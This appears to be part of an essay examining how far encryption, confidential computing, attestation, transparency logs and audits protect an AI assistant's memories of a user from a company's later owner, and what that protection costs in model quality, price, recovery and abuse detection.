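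In a hypothetical example, 300 of an assistant's 1,000 users leave when they hear that it is being sold. If the company had stored the assistant's memories of them as readable text, the new owner could use the memories of all 1,000 people on the first day. With encryption, it could read the memories of at most the 700 who stayed, and under confidential computing it could do so only after changing the software. It could also read everything those 700 people said from then on.

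The owner can change the software in two ways. It can alter the phone app to upload notes before encrypting them or to skip the attestation check. It can also register new server software that copies the notes, and have the phone accept it. Apple's devices accept only server software that Apple has approved. This protects users from Google, which runs some of the data centers, but not from Apple or a company that bought Apple. WhatsApp's app likewise contains a fixed list of checks, but Meta writes the app and can change the list. Amazon used the same kind of control over its Echo speakers to withdraw the setting that kept recordings at home.

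The owner might be able to use Irene's data for ads without copying it. Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program serves Irene's interests. Software in the protected area could compare her debt with a list of ads, choose one for a loan and send it to her phone along with the answer. The owner would never see the debt, but could still bill the lender from totals, since Google's system already has a way to send anonymous statistics out of protected hardware. Running ad software there is plausible, because in *Move fast, make shit* the blogger deeglaze lists Google's Confidential Match, an advertising product, among the uses of confidential computing.

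Such an owner could earn money from Irene's memories and still truthfully claim that nobody can read them. Encryption can enforce a company's promise not to show memories to advertisers, but it can't enforce a promise not to use them to choose ads.

Finally, a company can switch off the private version. Meta confirmed that it would remove end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages after 8 May 2026, according to Particle News. If the company behind an assistant did this, Irene would have to choose between losing the assistant's memory of her and moving it to storage the company could read.

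### Making hostile updates visible

Several safeguards make it harder to slip in a hostile update unnoticed. If the company publishes its code, outsiders can look for a line that copies memories. The servers might run different code, but reproducible builds let outsiders check. Anyone who compiles the published code gets exactly the same program, with the same fingerprint, and can compare that fingerprint with the one the server reports. Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, says in its documentation that rebuilding the software is fine for an occasional audit but too slow for every connection, so its system publishes each fingerprint in a public log run by an outside organization.

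A public log also makes it risky to target one person. To give only Irene's phone a special version of the server software, the owner would have to list that version publicly. Apple promised in 2024 that its devices would send data only to "publicly listed software" (quoted in Willison, 2024, *11th June 2024*), and it publishes the programs themselves for inspection. At its launch in November 2025, Google's system published only fingerprints, which show that a program has changed but not how. Google said it would later let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

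Meta gives eligible researchers access to its server programs, but it keeps its models and system prompts private and logs only their fingerprints. It could add a hidden advertising instruction, such as to recommend consolidation loans to anyone in debt, and outsiders would see only that the prompt had changed. An audit by the security firm NCC Group (2025) covered the prompts for message summaries, but it can't cover prompts that Meta writes later.

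Audits do find serious problems. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of which could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy protections. The firm's first lesson is never to trust data that the measurement leaves out, which an operator could use to change how an approved program behaves. In Google's system, NCC Group found that timing could leak information from the relay that hides users' network addresses, according to The Hacker News (2025).

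These findings count in favor of the audits, because the companies could fix what the auditors found. But an auditor needs the owner's cooperation, and a new owner could decline to renew the contract. Someone also has to read the log, but Meta releases a new version of its basic server software about once a week, and few outsiders will examine every one.

A log exposes a hostile update but doesn't stop it. The phone could stop one by refusing any new version that an independent organization hadn't also signed. The key holder in the contract clause could be that organization, and would then control both the keys and the software that may use them. The rule would have to cover the phone app too, or the owner could remove the check with an ordinary app update.

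### Attacks on the hardware

All this assumes that no one can extract secrets from the chip. Kaviani and colleagues make that assumption too, but they cite many attacks, several from 2025. In one, researchers followed a protected program on an Intel chip in tiny steps and watched the traces it left in the chip's cache, a small store of recently used data. Another made a server use two addresses for the same piece of memory, which let the server's operator get around the protection. Others used differences in timing or disturbed the memory of graphics chips.

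Some attacks require physical access to the server, which its owner has and most hackers don't. In October 2025, researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to extract keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD machines in an attack called TEE.fail. These included some of the keys that sign attestation reports. With a stolen signing key, an owner could make an unprotected server pass as a protected one.

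Intel and AMD replied that these products aren't designed to stop physical attacks. According to Meta's paper, AMD also excludes some attacks that need no physical access, including ones that spy on a program through a shared cache, so software has to guard against those. Meta also acknowledges that the graphics chips in its system don't encrypt their own memory or the links between them. Meta relies partly on the speed of those links and on the lack, so far, of commercial equipment for tapping them.

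Apple tries not to depend on any one chip. For components that could leak user data, its system on Google's servers requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers, so an attacker who extracted one company's key would still need another's. The system also keeps a public-style ledger of all its machines.

The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026) argues that confidential computing's list of known vulnerabilities grows every year and that attestation doesn't work at scale, but it still supports the technology and praises Apple's and Signal's use of it. That seems reasonable, because extracting keys from thousands of servers would be slow, hard to hide from staff and probably illegal. A new owner could more easily reach the same memories through a software update, so control over updates is the bigger weakness for Irene.

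### What the protection costs

Keeping everything on the phone means using a weaker model. Even among recent phones, only the iPhone Air and the iPhone 17 Pro models can run Apple's most powerful on-device model, and the newest Siri needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro. Someone with an older or cheaper phone would have to choose between less privacy and a less useful assistant.

Private cloud services can use larger models, but they lose other features. An assistant can't reorganize Irene's memories overnight if only her phone can unlock them. Opal instead does a little maintenance each time she uses it. Web search is harder to keep private, because a search engine has to read the query. In Meta's system, the model writes up to five queries of at most 100 characters each, which leave the protected area as readable text. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity and lets people turn searches off,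 but a query about maternity pay at a named employer could still reveal a lot.

The user may also have to pay more. A post in the forum thread *Confer* lists a free plan limited to 20 messages a day, five active chats and a basic model, and full access for about $35 a month. A company that can't use its customers' memories for ads or training has fewer ways to pay for free accounts. Irene, who has a free account because she is short of money, might not be able to afford this protection.

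If Irene breaks her only phone and loses the key, the company can't restore memories it can't decrypt. She could write down a recovery code or use a second device, but many people won't. The company could keep a spare key for her, but a future owner of the company could then use it to decrypt her memories. Giving the spare to an independent key holder would be safer.

Encryption also makes it harder to detect abuse. Meta's system can run safety checks inside the protected area, but it is designed so that Meta can't infer the results, even from the amount of traffic. The software can therefore refuse a dangerous request, but Meta can't easily tell who made it. In *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*, Muffett expects the plan to encrypt Meta AI's chats to cause a "safety regulatory meltdown".

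That worry is legitimate, but it could also give an owner a respectable reason to remove the encryption. Particle News reports that Meta made its change to Instagram to detect child sexual abuse material. An assistant's new owner could give the same reason, whether or not it also wanted the memories for ads.
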